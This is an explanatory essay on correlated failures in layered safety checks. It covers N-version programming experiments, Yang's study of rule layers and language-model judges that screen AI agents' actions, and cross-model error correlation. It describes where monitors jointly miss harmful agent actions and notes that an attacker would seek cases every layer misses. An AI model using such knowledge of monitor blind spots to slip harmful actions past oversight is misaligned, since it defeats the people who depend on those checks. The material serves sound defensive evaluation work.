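Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) treats diversity requirements, communication protocols and isolation between teams as part of the method. The critics also reported that a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found very few identical faults.

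In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected to counting identical faults, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes. The Los Angeles group had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, did test this and also rejected independence. The reply is strong on the statistical point, although all these experiments used students and small programs.

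Part of the dispute was over whether voting was useless, which Knight and Leveson had not claimed. They had rejected only the independence of failures, and only for one task. In their data, voting helped a great deal, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and the average group of three gave no correct majority on about 40 per million. Given the failure rates of the individual programs, independent failures would have reduced the figure for groups of three to about 1 per million.

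In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The blog post counts at least 424 inputs with joint failures within each language, so almost the same inputs caused failures in all three, and using different languages gave little protection against joint failures.

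Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. In a safety stack, the written policy serves as the specification, so two filters could make the same mistake because both misapply the same unclear rule.

### Rules and language models checking the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents miss the same actions. These agents carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, and the checks examine each proposed action before it runs, much as an input classifier examines a request. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. Four general-purpose language models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, acted as judges. A layer could also refer an action to a human, which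 counts as a catch in the table.

| Pair | Missed by each | Joint misses expected under independence | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 59 and 59 (10.5% each) | 6 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |
| Rule layer and one of these judges | 75 (13.4%) and 59 (10.5%) | 8 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |

Putting the first row into the formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between the two judges. The correlation between the rule layer and the judge is close to zero.

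The two judges missed 59 cases each, 29 of them the same, so comparing them would have left about half of each judge's misses undetected. Comparing the judge with the rule layer instead would have left only 7 of its 59 misses (12 percent) undetected.

Testers can estimate how many harmful actions two layers both missed from the number that only one caught, but the estimate assumes that the layers' misses are independent. Suppose people review every action that at least one of the two judges caught. They would find 471 harmful actions that both judges caught, 30 that only the first caught and 30 that only the second caught. Under independence, both judges would have missed 30 × 30 ÷ 471, or about 2, but they actually missed 29. For the rule layer and the judge, the same method gives 68 × 52 ÷ 433, or about 8, and the true number was 7. The method works for layers with uncorrelated misses but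 greatly underestimates the joint misses of the two judges, the pair that had more of them.

Adding more judges did not help much. Of the 29 actions that the first two judges both missed, a third Anthropic judge also missed 26. If referrals to a human count as misses, all four judges missed the same 19 actions, and adding the rule layer reduced this to 2.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to a stack. Adding rules for cloud systems lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, with referrals again counted as misses. But stacks of three judges and the rule layer let through the same actions as before, because the judges already caught everything relevant that the new rules caught.

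### Limits of the near-independent result

The low overlap between the rule layer and the judge depends partly on the mix of actions. Yang combined three collections, one of which covered subjects the rules did not target, such as cloud systems and databases. Of the 87 harmful actions in that collection, the rule layer missed 46, while the published figures imply that the judge missed only 1. The other two collections, which developers had used to tune or patch the rules, contained 473 harmful actions. The judge missed 58 of these and the rule layer missed 29. Both layers missed the same 6 actions, whereas between 3 and 4 shared misses would be expected if their misses were independent. These numbers are too small to establish a correlation, but they suggest that the two layers look independent partly because they are weak on different subjects. Such layers complement each other, but a stack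 that mostly receives one kind of request would benefit less.

Even in the combined data, 7 joint misses are too few to establish independence. The 95 percent confidence interval for the joint miss rate is 0.5 to 2.6 percent. None of the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge met the standard for independence that Yang had set in advance.

The reason the judges' misses coincide is also unclear. The judges may reason in similar ways, or some cases may be hard for any judge. Suppose each judge misses half of the hardest fifth of cases and none of the rest. Even if the judges miss those hard cases independently of each other, they will jointly miss a quarter of that fifth, or 5 percent of all cases, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Yang's estimates of the share of the excess joint misses that difficulty explains range from 31.8 to 61.8 percent, depending on how one measures difficulty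 and counts referrals. The data are not sufficient to determine which estimate is right.

The study measured rates on fixed collections of actions, with nobody trying to get past the checks. A determined attacker would look for cases that every layer misses, so the 1.3 percent figure is little evidence of protection against one. On a further collection from another team, every layer missed most of the harmful actions, and the misses of the rule layer and each judge were only about midway between independence and complete overlap. During the main study, an unrequested model version answered 50 of the 112 batches for one judge. A repeat with fixed versions changed the individual miss rates but again showed much more overlap between judges than between a judge and the rules.

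Alotaibi and Ahmed studied a stack of seven safeguards around a language model. They found no pair of safeguards whose failures were clearly more correlated than the failures in two repeat runs of the same test without any safeguards.

### Errors shared by models from different companies

Yang tested a fifth judge, from another company, DeepSeek. Its misses were about as correlated with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges as the Anthropic judges' misses were with one another.

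Larger studies on other tasks have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. After allowing for accuracy, sharing a provider raised this agreement by only about two percentage points on the same set.

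A filter that can only allow or block has just one way to be wrong about a harmful request, so what matters is how often two filters are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

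n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, so comparing the judges would not have revealed those 29 errors. Some of the judges' errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

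Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. If this holds for safety filters, differential testing will reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors as filters improve. Language models acting as graders also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. This supports the earlier concern about automated graders that share a filter's blind spots.

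Using different models still helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30 percent.

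### Choosing a comparison system

A tester looking for a filter's misses should first compare it with a system that works differently, such as a rule layer for a language-model judge. Changing only the provider seems to help much less. Yang compared only two mechanisms, so that study doesn't show how well a small purpose-built classifier would do. Frequent disagreement doesn't show that two systems miss different cases. Guard models often disagree, partly because their policies differ, and Yang's two judges disagreed on 60 harmful actions but both missed another 29.

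The comparison system also has to be competent on the cases in the test. On the 87 harmful actions in the collection that the rules did not target, comparing the rule layer with the judge would have produced 45 disagreements, all of them misses by the rule layer. The comparison would not have revealed the judge's only miss, because the rule layer missed it too. Compiler testers have less trouble with this because GCC and LLVM both do the whole job well. Hu found that several guard models missed more harmful items outside the categories their documentation covers, so a tester should check that coverage before using a guard as a reference.

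A comparison system that blocks too much causes the opposite problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the filter under test misses 10 of them and correctly allows all the harmless ones. If the comparison system flags 85 percent of harmless requests, as one of Hu's models did, the tester must search through more than 8,400 false alarms to find at most 10 real misses.

Both systems should apply the same policy and choose from the same set of decisions. In Yang's study, the OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8 percent if it counted as a miss. Five of the study's conclusions changed with this choice, so a tester should decide how to treat referrals before comparing the systems.

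A tester can compare candidates directly with a modest set of labelled cases. The tester runs each candidate on harmful requests that the filter is known to miss and counts how many it catches, then runs it on harmless requests to count false alarms. The known misses should come from human review or user reports where possible, because misses found by comparing the filter with a language model leave out the mistakes that the two share.
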